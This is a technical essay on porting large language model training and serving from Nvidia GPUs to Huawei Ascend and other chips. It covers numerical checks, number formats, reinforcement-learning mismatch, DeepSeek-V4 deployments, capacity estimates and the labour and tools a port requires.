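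A training run of several thousand steps tests all the parts together and gives small errors time to build up. Both platforms start from the same weights and read the same data in the same order. To judge the gap between the loss curves, engineers need to know how much two runs on the old platform differ when only the random seed changes. If that difference is 0.1 per cent, a gap of 1 per cent between the platforms needs an explanation, but a gap of 0.05 per cent does not. A recipient without the original chips needs the original developer's loss records for this comparison. Comparing the run with a 32-bit run on the recipient's own chips can reveal rounding problems, but not a logical error that both runs share.

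Several thousand steps may also be too few. *HiFloat4 Format for Language Model Pre-training on Ascend NPUs* (Taghian, Peng and colleagues, 2026), a Huawei study of 4-bit training, cites Nvidia researchers who saw instabilities appear late in much longer runs.

Benchmark scores can reveal damage to a particular skill that the average loss hides, but they come late, don't identify the cause, and are noisy. If a model gets 80 per cent of 500 questions right, its score has a standard error of 1.8 points from chance alone. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, Taghian and colleagues' 4-bit models scored between 5.0 points above and 7.2 points below their 16-bit counterparts, although every 4-bit model was worse at predicting text. A good benchmark score is therefore weak evidence that a port is correct if nobody has compared the loss curves.

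### Ant Group's Ling models

Ant Group, the Chinese company behind the payment service Alipay, found that the single-operation tests can miss problems. Its Ling team pre-trained Ling-Plus on 9 trillion tokens across five hardware configurations. The model is a mixture of experts with 290 billion weights, 28.8 billion of which are active per token. *Every FLOP Counts* (2025), the team's report, identifies the accelerators only by letter, so the last column below is an inference from their ratings.

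| Device | Peak rate (trillion operations/s) | Memory (GB) | Cost per hour (yuan) | FP8 | Chip with similar ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 370 | 64 | 7 | no | Ascend 910B |
| B | 120 | 96 | 4.5 | no | unclear |
| C | 312 | 80 | 10 | no | A100 or A800 |
| D | 989 | 80 | 27.5 | yes | H100 or H800 |
| E | 147 | 96 | 5.64 | yes | H20 |

Before moving the training run, the team checked that basic operations and communication routines gave the same results across platforms, apart from small rounding errors. The checks passed, but the loss still converged very differently after the move.

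The team then compared the training frameworks module by module, first matching the forward pass through the attention, feed-forward and router modules. In the process, it resolved differences in tensor parallelism, corrected some communication operations, and fixed the calculation of the auxiliary loss, an extra term that encourages the router to spread tokens evenly among the experts. Once the forward pass matched, the team could trace errors in the gradients, particularly the router's.

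The report doesn't give the exact bugs, but a hypothetical case shows how tests of single operations could miss such an error. Suppose four chips each calculate the same auxiliary loss, and the software adds the four copies when it should average them. The router then receives a gradient from that loss four times as large as intended, even though every addition is correct.

The team also encountered loss spikes and linked some of them to malfunctioning accelerators. When a wide spike occurs, its software skips the update, saves the data and retries the step. If the same data then gives a normal loss on other chips, faulty hardware is a more likely cause than bad data. The software also monitors the updates from each worker, a unit that trains its own copy of the model, and excludes workers whose updates look abnormal.

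Ling-Plus scored almost the same on devices A and D, with 82.3 and 82.5 on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, and 78.8 on both devices on MATH, a mathematics test. The largest gap, 33.3 to 26.7 on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition, is two questions out of 30. *Every FLOP Counts* does not say whether Ant trained a separate model on each device or ran the same weights on both. If it ran the same weights, the scores are evidence about serving, not training. The corrected loss curve on device A is better evidence that the port worked.

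Ant estimates that training on a trillion tokens cost 6.35 million yuan on device D and 5.08 million on lower-specification hardware, or 20 per cent less. If the cheaper system used only device A, it needed about 726,000 chip-hours, compared with 231,000 on device D. Model FLOPs utilisation (MFU) would then be about 18 per cent on A and 21 per cent on D, assuming the usual six operations per active weight per token. Device A costs 32 per cent less per unit of peak arithmetic, but its lower MFU would have reduced the saving to 20 per cent. Over 9 trillion tokens, that saving comes to about 11 million yuan, or $1.6 million, before subtracting the cost of the engineers who did the alignment.

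### FP8 and FP4 on Nvidia and Ascend

Ant could run the same 16-bit arithmetic on all five devices. Shorter formats are harder to port because the two chipmakers support different ones.

Nvidia's FP8 comes in two versions. E4M3 has four exponent bits, which set its range, and three mantissa bits, which set its precision. Its largest value is 448. E5M2 has one more exponent bit and one fewer mantissa bit, which raises the largest value to 57,344 but lowers precision. Developers often use E4M3 in the forward pass and E5M2 for gradients, though DeepSeek used E4M3 for both in V3. In *Ascend HiFloat8 Format for Deep Learning* (2024), Huawei proposed HiF8 as a single format for the forward and backward passes. It has more precision for numbers near one and less for very large or small ones.

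The four-bit formats MXFP4 and NVFP4 can store only the magnitudes 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, so each block of neighbouring numbers shares a scaling factor that brings them into this range. If one number in the block is 100 times as large as the rest and scales to 6, the others scale to 0.06 and round to zero. With smaller blocks, fewer numbers are lost this way, but more scaling factors are required.

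| Format | Bits per number, with block scales | Numbers per block | Nvidia | Ascend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP8 | 8 | set by software | H100 onward | 950 onward |
| MXFP8 | 8.25 | 32 | Blackwell | 950 onward |
| HiF8 | 8 | none | no | 950 onward |
| MXFP4 | 4.25 | 32 | Blackwell | 950 onward (announced) |
| NVFP4 | 4.5 | 16 | Blackwell | no |
| HiF4 | 4.5 | 64 | no | 960 (planned) |

The Ascend entries follow the plans that Xu (2025), then Huawei's rotating chairman, set out in his keynote speech, *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect*. He promised the first Ascend 950 chips, with MXFP4 support, for early 2026. In April 2026, Taghian and colleagues wrote that no Ascend chip yet supported MXFP4 directly. Either the first 950 chips were late, they lacked the feature, or the researchers did not count them.

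Chips with FP8 are now reaching customers. Huawei scheduled its Ascend 950 cloud service to launch on 30 September in China and 30 November elsewhere, according to TechNode's *Huawei sets commercial launch dates for Ascend 950 AI cluster cloud service* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Huawei details AI accelerator roadmap, pulls in next-generation Ascend NPUs* reports that Huawei expects many Chinese developers to start training on the 950DT, the training version, only in 2027. A recipient with 910Cs has to run FP8 training code in 16 bits. This is the numerically safer direction to convert because it removes most of the scaling problems, but training uses more memory and runs more slowly.

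### Which settings carry over

Learning rates should carry over if the model, batch size and precision stay the same. In Ant's small-scale experiments, the best batch size and learning rate depended mainly on total computation, while the number of experts made no significant difference. Those experiments didn't compare chips or number formats, so a recipient that switches to a lower-precision format should test a few lower learning rates.

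Scaling factors and the fixes that go with them are much less portable. Taghian and colleagues trained three models, with 1, 8 and 30 billion weights, on 50 billion tokens each. They simulated the 4-bit formats on Ascend 910B chips, so the results concern accuracy and not speed. They tested several fixes:

- Per-tensor scaling applies one more scaling factor to a whole table of numbers.
- Stochastic rounding turns 2.3 into 2 most of the time and into 3 in 30 per cent of cases, so that the errors average out.
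- A Hadamard transform mixes neighbouring numbers, which spreads an extreme value over many of them.

On the smallest model, HiF4 trained without any fix and ended with a loss 1.55 per cent above the 16-bit run. NVFP4 covers a range of only 22 doublings, compared with HiF4's 69, so it diverged until the team added per-tensor scaling. Stochastic rounding improved NVFP4 slightly once that scaling was in place, but raised HiF4's loss gap by 4.56 percentage points. Using an NVFP4 recipe unchanged on a HiF4 chip could therefore make training much worse.

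The study's claim that stochastic rounding is necessary for MXFP4 is weaker, because leaving it out of the full recipe only raised the gap from 1.79 to 1.83 per cent. The study also doesn't establish that Huawei's HiF4 format is more accurate than Nvidia's NVFP4. With each format's best recipe, the two differed by at most 0.14 points, which could be chance. The study also used 4 bits for some layers that Nvidia's own recipe keeps at higher precision.

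Fixes that address the model's own behaviour should be easier to reuse. Ant normalized the weights of Ling-Plus's output layer and penalized extreme router scores to keep training stable. Neither method depends on a particular chip or format.

### Reinforcement learning on two sets of kernels

Reinforcement learning is especially sensitive to numerical differences because it usually runs the model in two programs. A serving engine such as vLLM generates answers quickly, and a training engine such as Megatron recalculates each token's probability and updates the weights. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that differences in kernels, order of addition and precision lead the two engines to compute different probabilities even with identical weights. The training engine therefore learns, in effect, from a slightly different model's answers.

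Small differences can compound over a long answer. If the training engine's probability is 1 per cent higher for every one of 1,000 tokens, its probability for the whole answer is about 21,000 times as high. Random differences of the same size would typically change it by a factor of only about 1.4.

*Diagnosing Training Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) compared the engines on the same 16-bit weights of Alibaba's Qwen3-8B. In an answer to a competition mathematics problem, the engines sometimes gave the highest probability to different tokens.

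In September 2025 Thinking Machines Lab, an American AI company, measured a related effect within a single serving engine. It gave a larger Qwen3 model the same prompt 1,000 times with random sampling switched off and got 80 different answers. The answers varied because the engine added numbers in a different order depending on how many requests it was handling at once. With kernels that kept the order fixed, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a separate reinforcement-learning test, the model's reward collapsed partway through training when the lab did not correct for the mismatch between the serving and training engines, but training ran smoothly when the two engines agreed bit for bit.

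A common correction is importance sampling, which multiplies each token's update by the token's probability under the training engine divided by its probability under the serving engine. If the training engine gives a token a probability of 0.18 and the serving engine gives it 0.20, the weight is 0.9. *FP8-RL* (2026) describes versions that cap extreme weights or leave out unreliable tokens. The usual token-by-token correction is incomplete because it doesn't account for how likely each engine was to produce the preceding text.

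Other methods reduce the mismatch itself. *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists FP16 training, a 32-bit output layer and router replay, in which the training engine reuses the experts selected by the serving engine. FP16 has three more bits of precision than BF16, so it rounds eight times as finely, but it covers a narrower range. *Avalon-M1* (2026) describes a system that uses one engine and one set of weights for both training and serving, along with router replay and 32-bit output calculations.

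A recipient that generates answers on Ascend and trains on Nvidia chips cannot use a single set of kernels, but it can still use importance sampling, router replay and a 32-bit output layer. Before a long run, it can score the same batch of answers on both platforms and compare the probabilities token by token. If the differences are large or mostly in the same direction, running both jobs on one platform may be worth the loss of speed.

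## Running existing weights on other chips

A recipient that only wants to use a finished model does not need the backward pass, the optimizer or the long checks of the loss curve. The weights do not need porting because they are tables of numbers, and an Ascend chip reads a stored 0.25 as the same 0.25 that an H100 wrote. But the recipient needs software that combines the tables in the right order. Mistakes in that software do less harm than mistakes in training code. A biased kernel can spoil weeks of training by corrupting the weights, but serving does not change the weights, so an engineer can correct the kernel and start again.

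### What the weight files leave out

Weight files usually give each table a name and list its dimensions, so a recipient can work out how many layers and experts a model has. Someone who holds nothing but these files may still lack several things:

| Missing piece | What it does | Result if it is missing or wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Model structure | Sets the order of operations, the way the model tracks word positions and the rule for choosing experts | Meaningless or slightly worse text |
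| Number format | Explains how to decode the bits and apply the scaling factors | Wrong values for the weights |
| Tokenizer | Turns text into token numbers and back | Unreadable input and output |
| Prompt format | Marks where a user's message ends and the answer begins, and how the model calls tools | Rambling answers and failed tool calls |
| Serving software | Supplies the kernels, stores the KV cache and groups users' requests | Slow output or none |

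Developers of open models publish most of the structural details needed to run their weights. A recipient that obtained a closed model's inference code along with its weights would also have most of these details, even if the kernels in that code did not run on its own chips. With the weights alone, the recipient would have to reconstruct the model's structure, which is harder for newer designs. MindStudio's *RFC* (2026), a proposal to add DeepSeek-V4 to a simulation tool, lists the parts that the tool's developers had to implement, including a KV cache that some layers compress more than others, an indexer that selects which cached entries to read, and a fixed rule that assigns some tokens to experts. The dimensions of the weight tables reveal little about how such parts work.

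The prompt format can also be unusual. DeepSeek released V4-Pro without the standard template that most serving software uses, and instead supplied Python scripts to format the user's messages and parse the model's output.

A single wrong number in a model's structure can ruin the output without stopping the program. *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time* (Shan, Quilici and Chen, 2026) describes such a case in TensorRT-LLM, Nvidia's serving software. One of its kernels assumed that a model represents each token with 4,096 numbers, but V4-Pro uses 7,168. Nvidia's engineers removed the check that rejected the mismatch, and for more than a week the default settings produced invalid text without an immediate crash. Since this happened on the chipmaker's own hardware with a published model, a recipient who has to guess the model's structure should expect similar errors.

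### How many chips the weights need

The memory a model needs, in bytes, is the number of weights times the bits per weight, divided by eight. V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion weights. An Ascend device with 64 gigabytes of memory can use about 59 gigabytes of it, because the serving software keeps some in reserve.

| Bits per weight | Size of the weights | 64 GB devices needed for the weights alone |
|---|---|---|
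| 16 | 3.2 TB | 55 |
| 8 | 1.6 TB | 28 |
| 4 | 0.8 TB | 14 |

Real files are larger than the 4-bit row suggests. DeepSeek's published version of V4-Pro takes up about 960 gigabytes, according to vLLM's recipe for running it on GPUs. Storing every weight at 4.25 bits, which includes the scaling factors, would take 850 gigabytes, but DeepSeek keeps some weights at higher precision.

The chips also need memory for the KV cache and other intermediate results. vLLM's *DeepSeek V4 Pro*, a guide for Ascend users, specifies four servers of eight 64-gigabyte devices to run a version with 4-bit weights. Those 32 devices are more than twice the minimum in the table. Two servers would offer 944 usable gigabytes, slightly less than the size of DeepSeek's published file, which may be why the guide specifies four. Even so, 32 devices is tiny compared with a training cluster, and almost any organization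 with Ascend servers could hold one copy of the model.

### Converting the number format

DeepSeek stores V4's expert weights in a 4-bit floating-point format and most of its attention weights in an 8-bit one. The 910B and 910C cannot calculate in either format. They can use 16-bit floating-point numbers and INT8, which represents each value as a whole number from −128 to 127 multiplied by a scaling factor.

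One solution is to expand every weight to 16 bits. This adds almost no rounding error, but V4-Pro would then fill 55 devices and generate text more slowly, because the chips would have to read two to four times as many bytes for each token.

Converting to INT8 saves memory but changes the weights slightly. Suppose a group of weights includes 12.7 and 0.04. With a scaling factor of 0.1, INT8 stores the first exactly, as 127, and rounds the second to zero. FP8 has finer steps near zero and coarser steps for larger values, so it stores 12.7 as 13 and 0.04 as about 0.039. A model trained in FP8 may depend on small weights that a careless conversion to INT8 would erase.

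*Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (Zuo, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how Huawei and the Chinese cloud company SiliconFlow converted DeepSeek-R1, a 671-billion-weight model, without retraining it. They used 8-bit integers (INT8) for the large matrix multiplications and kept sensitive parts, such as some normalization layers, at 16 or 32 bits. To reduce rounding errors, they multiplied weights by a factor and divided the matching inputs by the same factor. This leaves the exact product unchanged but changes the rounding error in the weights and inputs, so they searched for the factor that brought the rounded result closest to the original. They also spread extreme values over neighbouring numbers and chose separate limits for small blocks of weights.

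The converted model scored at most 0.73 points lower than DeepSeek's own online service on 11 of 16 benchmarks, and up to 2.1 points higher on the other five. Differences this small could be due to chance. Although the evidence comes from the companies that did the conversion, it suggests that a skilled team can convert a large model from FP8 to INT8 with little loss.

Each new release needs its own conversion. vLLM's *DeepSeek V4 Flash* says DeepSeek published new weights for that model on 31 July 2026, and it directs Ascend users to a separately converted file. Users of an open model can download a file that someone else converted and tested, but a recipient of closed weights would have to convert each version itself.

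Newer chips remove part of the conversion work. According to vLLM's *DeepSeek-V4-Flash*, the Ascend 950DT runs DeepSeek's original files without conversion. But a chip with circuits for a model's number formats still needs kernels that use them. When V4-Pro came out, Shan and colleagues could not use its original mix of 4-bit and 8-bit weights on AMD's MI355X, so they had to run an 8-bit version until AMD's engineers got the 4-bit experts working.

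### A field study on 16 Ascend devices

*On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* (Yu, 2026) gives an independent account of what this work involves. Yu, a researcher at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, Shenzhen, ran two versions of DeepSeek-V4-Flash on one server with 16 Ascend 910 devices. The first was a text model that graded answers from other AI systems. Its weights were converted to 8 bits and took up about 300 gigabytes. The second added an image-reading component to the same language model, used 16-bit weights and took up about 540 gigabytes.

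Yu used vLLM-Ascend, a plugin that adapts the vLLM serving engine to Huawei's chips, and had to make twelve changes to its source code. In one case, the plugin reserved memory for sparse attention only if it detected a text model, so the image model started normally and crashed on its first real prompt. Other faults appeared because Yu had split the image model's layers into two successive groups, which the usual text setup does not do.

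One of those faults silently corrupted the output while the program kept running and producing text. V4 passes several parallel versions of each token's data from layer to layer. At the boundary between the two groups of devices, the plugin merged these versions into one and then copied the result back out, so versions that should have differed became identical. Yu fixed this by sending each version across the boundary separately.

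Yu also gave up several features that normally make serving faster:

| Feature | How it saves time | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence parallelism | Divides the intermediate results for a long text among devices | The pieces no longer matched in size once the software inserted image data |
| Fused expert communication | Combines the transfer of tokens to experts with other work | It needed token numbers that were missing during a start-up memory test |
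| Graph capture | Records a series of kernel launches and replays it | Yu avoided it on the image model, and on the text model it carried a warning of crashes and hangs |
| Speculative decoding | Drafts a token ahead and then checks it | It was unstable, and the safest setup left it off |

Under sustained load, the devices sometimes tried to read memory addresses that did not exist, which crashed the serving process. Yu could not trace these faults from the error messages, so a separate program checked the service every 30 seconds and restarted it when it failed. The study does not report how often this happened.

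The text model's total output peaked at about four streams of requests and fell at six, when dozens of requests were waiting. Each stream apparently sent many requests, and the engine could process up to 128 sequences at once, so four streams do not mean four users. Yu attributes the low limit to Huawei's software, but ran no matching test on GPUs and gives no absolute speeds, so the study doesn't show how much slower the Ascend server was.

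The server took several minutes to start, partly because it had to prepare kernels. Starts can be slow on NVIDIA chips as well as Ascend, and NVIDIA's guide to V4-Pro allows up to about 90 minutes for the first launch on H200s. Slow storage can also delay loading. Zuo and colleagues estimate that loading eight copies of a 671-gigabyte model at once from the same cloud storage would take about 43 minutes. If the copies shared one version in the servers' ordinary memory, the first load would take about five minutes and later ones about five seconds.

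After the corrections, the image model scored 57.8 per cent on MMMU, a test of college-level questions with pictures, and 48.0 per cent on the harder MMMU-Pro. Both scores matched or exceeded those of the same model in its original software. The tests have 900 and 1,730 questions, which gives the scores standard errors of about 1.6 and 1.2 points, so the results rule out serious corruption but not a small loss of quality. Yu says both models ran correctly but reports no comparable scores for the text model.

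Yu deliberately chose demanding models, and several of the twelve changes concerned only images or the split between groups of layers, so a simpler text model would probably need fewer. Yu also used a version of the plugin from its 0.13 series, while vLLM's current guide refers to version 0.25, so some of the faults have probably been fixed since. But a recipient of a closed model with an unusual design would again be using combinations of features that Huawei had never tested.

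### Same-day support for DeepSeek-V4

Chinese chipmakers give a much more optimistic account of running the same family of models. When DeepSeek published V4 on 24 April 2026, Huawei, Cambricon, Hygon and Moore Threads announced that their chips could run it that day, according to TrendForce's *Huawei Ascend, Cambricon and Hygon Completed Day 0 Adaptation to DeepSeek-V4* (2026). Huawei, Cambricon and Moore Threads claimed support for both V4-Pro and the smaller V4-Flash. MetaX, Baidu's Kunlunxin, Alibaba's T-Head and Iluvatar CoreX announced support only for V4-Flash. According to China Daily, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence said its FlagOS software ran V4-Flash on more than eight kinds of chip.

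These announcements show that many companies had working software, but they give little information about its speed or reliability. Huawei's claim has the best outside support. Shan and colleagues at SemiAnalysis found that only Nvidia's CUDA and Huawei's CANN offered good support on the first day, and they report that DeepSeek served part of its own online traffic from Huawei chips from the start. When DeepSeek released V3 and R1 over a year earlier, only CUDA worked immediately. But SemiAnalysis's published analysis of Huawei's software relies on a performance profile of V4-Flash, and a direct speed comparison with Nvidia's H200 and B200 was left for a later article.

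The AMD results show that a chip can "support" a model but run it too slowly to be practical. On the first day, V4-Pro ran on the MI355X but gave each user only one or two tokens a second, well below reading speed. Much of the software used generic fallback routines instead of kernels written for the chip. AMD's engineers replaced these routines one group at a time and raised throughput more than a hundredfold by day 26. A company could not have built a service on the MI355X with these weights until the kernels were ready.

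Huawei had a head start with DeepSeek's V4. Chow and Chen, in *Huawei, DeepSeek strengthen China’s AI self-reliance with collaboration on V4 model*, report that Huawei credited its results to close work with DeepSeek before the release. Shan and colleagues add that DeepSeek designed V4 partly with Ascend inference in mind. An American laboratory would not design a closed model for Ascend or brief Huawei's engineers before its release. Huawei might still help a Chinese recipient, but its engineers would first have to work out the model's structure.

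### DeepSeek-R1 on CloudMatrix384

Huawei's work on R1 shows how fast its chips can run a known model with help from specialists. Zuo and colleagues used 256 of the 910C chips in one CloudMatrix384 system, 96 for reading prompts (prefill) and 160 for generating answers (decode). Each of the 320 dies in the decode group ran one of the model's experts, so no die had to work through several in turn.

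| System | Prompt tokens read per second, per chip | Answer tokens generated per second, per chip |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei's software on the 910C | 5,655 | 1,943 |
| SGLang on the H100 | 6,288 | 2,172 |
| DeepSeek's software on the H800, test profile | 7,839 | 2,325 |
| DeepSeek's software on the H800, live service | 4,026 | 1,850 |

In the tests, the 910C generated text at 89 per cent of the H100's speed and 84 per cent of the H800's. DeepSeek's researchers had reportedly found a much lower figure earlier, 60 per cent of H100 performance, though the software and test conditions differed. Zuo and colleagues emphasize that Huawei's system produced more tokens per unit of rated computing power than the other systems. Tokens per chip should matter more to a recipient with a fixed number of chips, and on that measure the 910C trailed the Nvidia chips in every test. It beat only DeepSeek's live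 service, which had to handle uneven traffic.

The decode comparison is not exact, because Huawei's test handled 96 requests per chip and the Nvidia tests handled 128. The Huawei and SGLang results are both based on the assumption that 70 per cent of the tokens drafted by speculative decoding would be correct, but the rate might be different for real users' text.

Much of Huawei's performance came from the fast links between its chips. With 256 devices sharing the experts, collecting the experts' results took 149 microseconds on CloudMatrix384 and 360 on H800s. Overlapping this communication with computation therefore brought smaller gains. Alternating between two half-batches raised Huawei's decode speed by 6 to 9 per cent, while SGLang's developers had reported 35 per cent for a similar method on H100s. A recipient that copied the H100 schedule would get a working system but probably not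 the same improvement.

Huawei's results and Yu's are compatible. Huawei and SiliconFlow wrote kernels for one well-documented model and tested it on 256 chips, while Yu ran a newer design on a single server with public software. A recipient of a closed model would probably start closer to Yu's position and could approach Huawei's only after similar specialist work.

### Faults in Anthropic's own service

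Serving the same weights on several kinds of chip can be hard even for the model's owner. Anthropic runs its Claude models on three kinds of chip and aims for the same quality on all of them. *A postmortem of three recent issues* (Anthropic, 2025) explains how three faults made some of Claude's answers worse in August and September of that year.

In one fault unrelated to the type of chip, Anthropic's software sent some Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for much longer texts. This affected 0.8 per cent of the model's requests at first and 16 per cent in the worst hour.

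The other two involved TPUs. On 25 August, Anthropic's engineers introduced a faulty setting that occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context. A user writing in English might see a Thai word in the middle of the answer. Anthropic reversed the change on 2 September.

The remaining fault, which was harder to find, came from a mismatch in numerical precision. Claude's software calculated the probability of each possible next token in 16 bits, but the TPU's compiler ran some steps in 32 bits to save time. Two steps could then identify different tokens as most likely, and the top token sometimes disappeared from the list of candidates. Anthropic had worked around one form of this problem in December 2024. In August 2025 its engineers corrected the mismatch and removed the workaround, which had also been hiding a compiler bug. That bug made a fast method for finding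 the most likely tokens return completely wrong results for certain batch sizes.

Whether the bug appeared depended on which operations ran before and after it, and even on whether debugging tools were on. The same code gave correct results on ordinary processors. Anthropic eventually switched to an exact method and did more of the calculation in 32-bit precision, even though this was slightly slower.

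Anthropic's regular tests missed the damage, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Users' complaints were also confusing because each fault had different symptoms on different platforms. Anthropic knew the structure of its models, had years of experience with its chips and could ask Google's compiler engineers for help. A recipient would have none of these advantages. If the weights belonged to an unreleased model, the recipient also could not compare its results with a public service.

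The same account also shows that a faulty port can still be useful, since most of Claude's answers were normal throughout. A recipient that needed working code or research help might tolerate errors that a commercial laboratory would not. To find silent faults, it could follow Yu's advice and compare results layer by layer, as engineers do with ported training code. An ordinary processor could provide the reference results for a few short prompts.

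### How many users a stock of chips can serve

Once the software works, the number of chips limits how much a recipient can use the weights. Chow and Chen report that DeepSeek warned that V4's throughput would be limited until Huawei shipped large numbers of its 950PR systems in the second half of 2026. According to Fortune (2026), DeepSeek charged $3.48 per million output tokens for V4-Pro in April and expected to lower the price as production of the 950 grew. DeepSeek owned the weights and had Huawei's help, so its main shortage was evidently of chips.

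Huawei's R1 results allow a rough calculation for a hypothetical stock of 100,000 910Cs. SemiAnalysis thought Huawei could finish two to three times that many chips in 2025. If the recipient divides them as Huawei did, 37,500 read prompts and 62,500 generate answers. The number of answers they can generate at once is 62,500 times the number each chip can handle, which depends on how fast each user's text must appear:

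| Speed for each user (tokens/s) | Answers per decode chip | Simultaneous answers, 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 96 | 6.0 million |
| 41 | 24 | 1.5 million |
| 67 | 8 | 500,000 |

Most chatbot users are reading, typing or away at any given moment. If one registered user in 50 is waiting for an answer at the busiest time, chips that can generate 6 million answers at once are enough for 300 million users. An AI agent that works without pause is generating output nearly all the time, so the same chips could run at most about 6 million agents at the slowest speed, or 500,000 at the fastest.

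Those figures assume about 4,096 tokens of text per conversation, which is short for an agent. An agent that has read several files and run many commands might have accumulated 65,536 tokens, 16 times as many. If the total amount of text each chip can cache stays the same, it can serve six such agents instead of 96 short conversations, and the whole stock can serve 375,000 agents. The drop would be smaller for a model such as V4, which compresses its cache much more than R1 does.

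Processing prompts also takes up capacity. With Huawei's division of the chips, the system can process about 1.75 new prompt tokens for every token it generates. Summarizing documents requires a much higher ratio. A 4,096-token prompt takes 0.72 seconds of one chip's time to process and a 256-token answer takes 0.13 seconds to generate, so about 85 per cent of the chips would have to process prompts. The remaining 15 per cent could generate about 1.5 million answers at once, a quarter of the original figure. Reusing the cache from earlier prompts would recover some of this loss when many requests begin with the same text.

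A larger model would also reduce the number of conversations the chips can handle. R1 uses 37 billion weights for each token. The leading American laboratories do not publish this number for their closed models, but a model with 200 billion active weights would need about 5.4 times as much arithmetic per token. That would reduce the 6 million short conversations to roughly 1.1 million, even with software as well tuned as Huawei's. A recipient with H20s could do better per unit of arithmetic, since those chips are strong at generating text. The recipient also can't train on chips it is using for serving, so running a large population of agents would slow its work on its next model.

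## The time and labour a port takes, and the tools that reduce them

A single developer can get a large model to produce readable text on an unfamiliar chip. A company that wants to train on thousands of those chips may need its own engineers, the chipmaker's staff and months of work. An estimate of the effort therefore means little unless readers know whether the code only runs, also gives correct results, or is fast as well.

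### First run, correct run and efficient run

ds4-ascend, an open-source port of DeepSeek-V4-Flash to an older Ascend inference chip, has reached a first run. Its developer reports readable output in short tests with random sampling switched off, but claims nothing yet about long texts, batches of requests or use as a server. The code also accepts only one heavily compressed version of the weights.

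A correct run passes numerical checks like the ones Ant Group used for its Ling models. An efficient run also comes close to the speed the chip allows. The gap between the two can be large, as Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *TrainBridge*, found when they ported Modded-NanoGPT to Ascend. Modded-NanoGPT is a public competition to train a small language model to a fixed loss as fast as possible on eight H100s. These are the times for the fiftieth record:

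| Version | Chips | Training time (s) | Relative to the best GPU time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPU code, compiled | 8 H100s | 128 | 1.0 |
| GPU code, not compiled | 8 H100s | 338 | 2.6 |
| First correct port | 8 Ascend 910Cs | 563 | 4.4 |
| Port after tuning by an AI agent | 8 Ascend 910Cs | 257 | 2.0 |

The compiler in the first row is PyTorch's torch.compile, which merges small operations into larger kernels and removes needless copying. Huawei's compiler could not produce a working version of the whole program, so the first port ran its operations one by one.

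The missing compiler accounts for a factor of 2.6 in the port's 4.4-fold slowdown. That leaves a factor of about 1.7. The 910C's lower peak rate would explain a factor of 1.3 of that if "eight 910Cs" means eight packages rather than eight dies. On these figures, software causes most of the slowdown, as it did in the untuned V4-Pro run on the same chip.

### What ports have cost in labour

Developers publish speeds far more often than staff hours, so the evidence on labour is thin. McMahon cites a Financial Times report that Huawei sent engineering teams to Baidu, iFlytek and Tencent to help rewrite and tune their CUDA training code for CANN, but she gives no team sizes. She also quotes an intern who spent six months training models on the 910B, found few answers online and could solve some problems only with help from Huawei's engineers. By contrast, when SemiAnalysis tested Nvidia's H100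 and H200, Nvidia assigned it one engineer, and the testers hardly needed him.

Help from the chipmaker doesn't guarantee success. Huawei engineers reportedly worked on site during DeepSeek's failed attempt to train R2.

The figures for serving are better. AMD's engineers took 26 days to turn a barely usable version of V4-Pro into one with a hundred times the throughput, and Yu needed twelve source-code changes to run V4-Flash models on 16 Ascend devices. Neither figure converts easily into person-months, because nobody has published how many AMD engineers took part or how long Yu's changes took.

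A senior engineer usually takes several weeks to tune a matrix-multiplication kernel, according to *DeepSeek 开源算子工具大礼包，联手华为昇腾，手撕 CUDA 绑定！* ("DeepSeek open-sources a big package of kernel tools"), an article on the Chinese technology news site 雷峰网. At three weeks each, 20 kernels would take one engineer more than a year, or five engineers about three months.

How much of this work is worth doing depends on the number of chips. The same article cites a Bloomberg report that DeepSeek ordered at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs for $2.56 billion, or about $16,000 each. Making all of them 1 per cent faster would be worth as much as 1,600 more chips, or about $26 million. Assuming an engineer costs $200,000 a year, that would pay for nearly 130 engineer-years. For a recipient with 1,000 such chips, the same speedup would be worth $160,000, which is less than one engineer costs for a year. A small recipient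 might therefore reasonably stop at a slow but correct port.

### Three ways to reduce the rewriting

**Translation layers** redirect calls meant for Nvidia's software to another chipmaker's. Huawei's torch_npu adapter includes one, which the Intern Lumina U2 team switched on with a single import. The layer works only where Huawei has an equivalent operation, so it can't handle kernels that the training code's developers wrote themselves in CUDA.

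Some translators work at a lower level. The open-source project ZLUDA runs compiled CUDA programs on AMD's GPUs, which is feasible because those chips, like Nvidia's, execute threads in groups. The approach would suit the 910C much less well because its programmers have to plan each movement of data.

A recipient that only wants to run a trained model can convert the model instead of porting its code. ONNX, an open format that Meta and Microsoft developed in 2017, describes a model as a graph of standard operations, and Huawei maintains software that runs these graphs on its Ascend chips. McMahon cautions that some PyTorch operations don't export cleanly and others need custom kernels, so the newest model designs are likely to benefit least.

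**Shared kernel languages** let an engineer write a kernel once and have a compiler generate the instructions for each chip, using a separate backend for each platform. A laboratory that runs 50 kernels on four platforms would ideally need only 50 kernels and four backends, instead of 200 kernels written and maintained separately.

In Triton, OpenAI's kernel language, the programmer describes operations on blocks of numbers and the compiler determines much of the data movement. In *SLAI T-Rex*, the compiler did not make full use of the 910C cores' own buffers, so the Shenzhen team rewrote important Triton kernels in AscendC.

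TileLang, which began at Peking University, gives the programmer more control. In Python-like code, the programmer specifies the block sizes, the level of memory that holds each block, and how many blocks to load ahead while the chip calculates. The compiler then adds the code for copying and synchronization. 雷峰网 reports that a matrix multiplication takes just over 30 lines in TileLang and more than 500 in CUDA. A short kernel is easier to revise when the chip changes, though line counts are a poor measure of working time.

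Each type of chip needs its own backend with its own optimizations, as the article itself explains, so its claim that one set of code can run on every chip goes too far. The programmer's choices may not carry over either, since blocks that fit into an H100's fast memory can be too large for that of AMD's MI300X.

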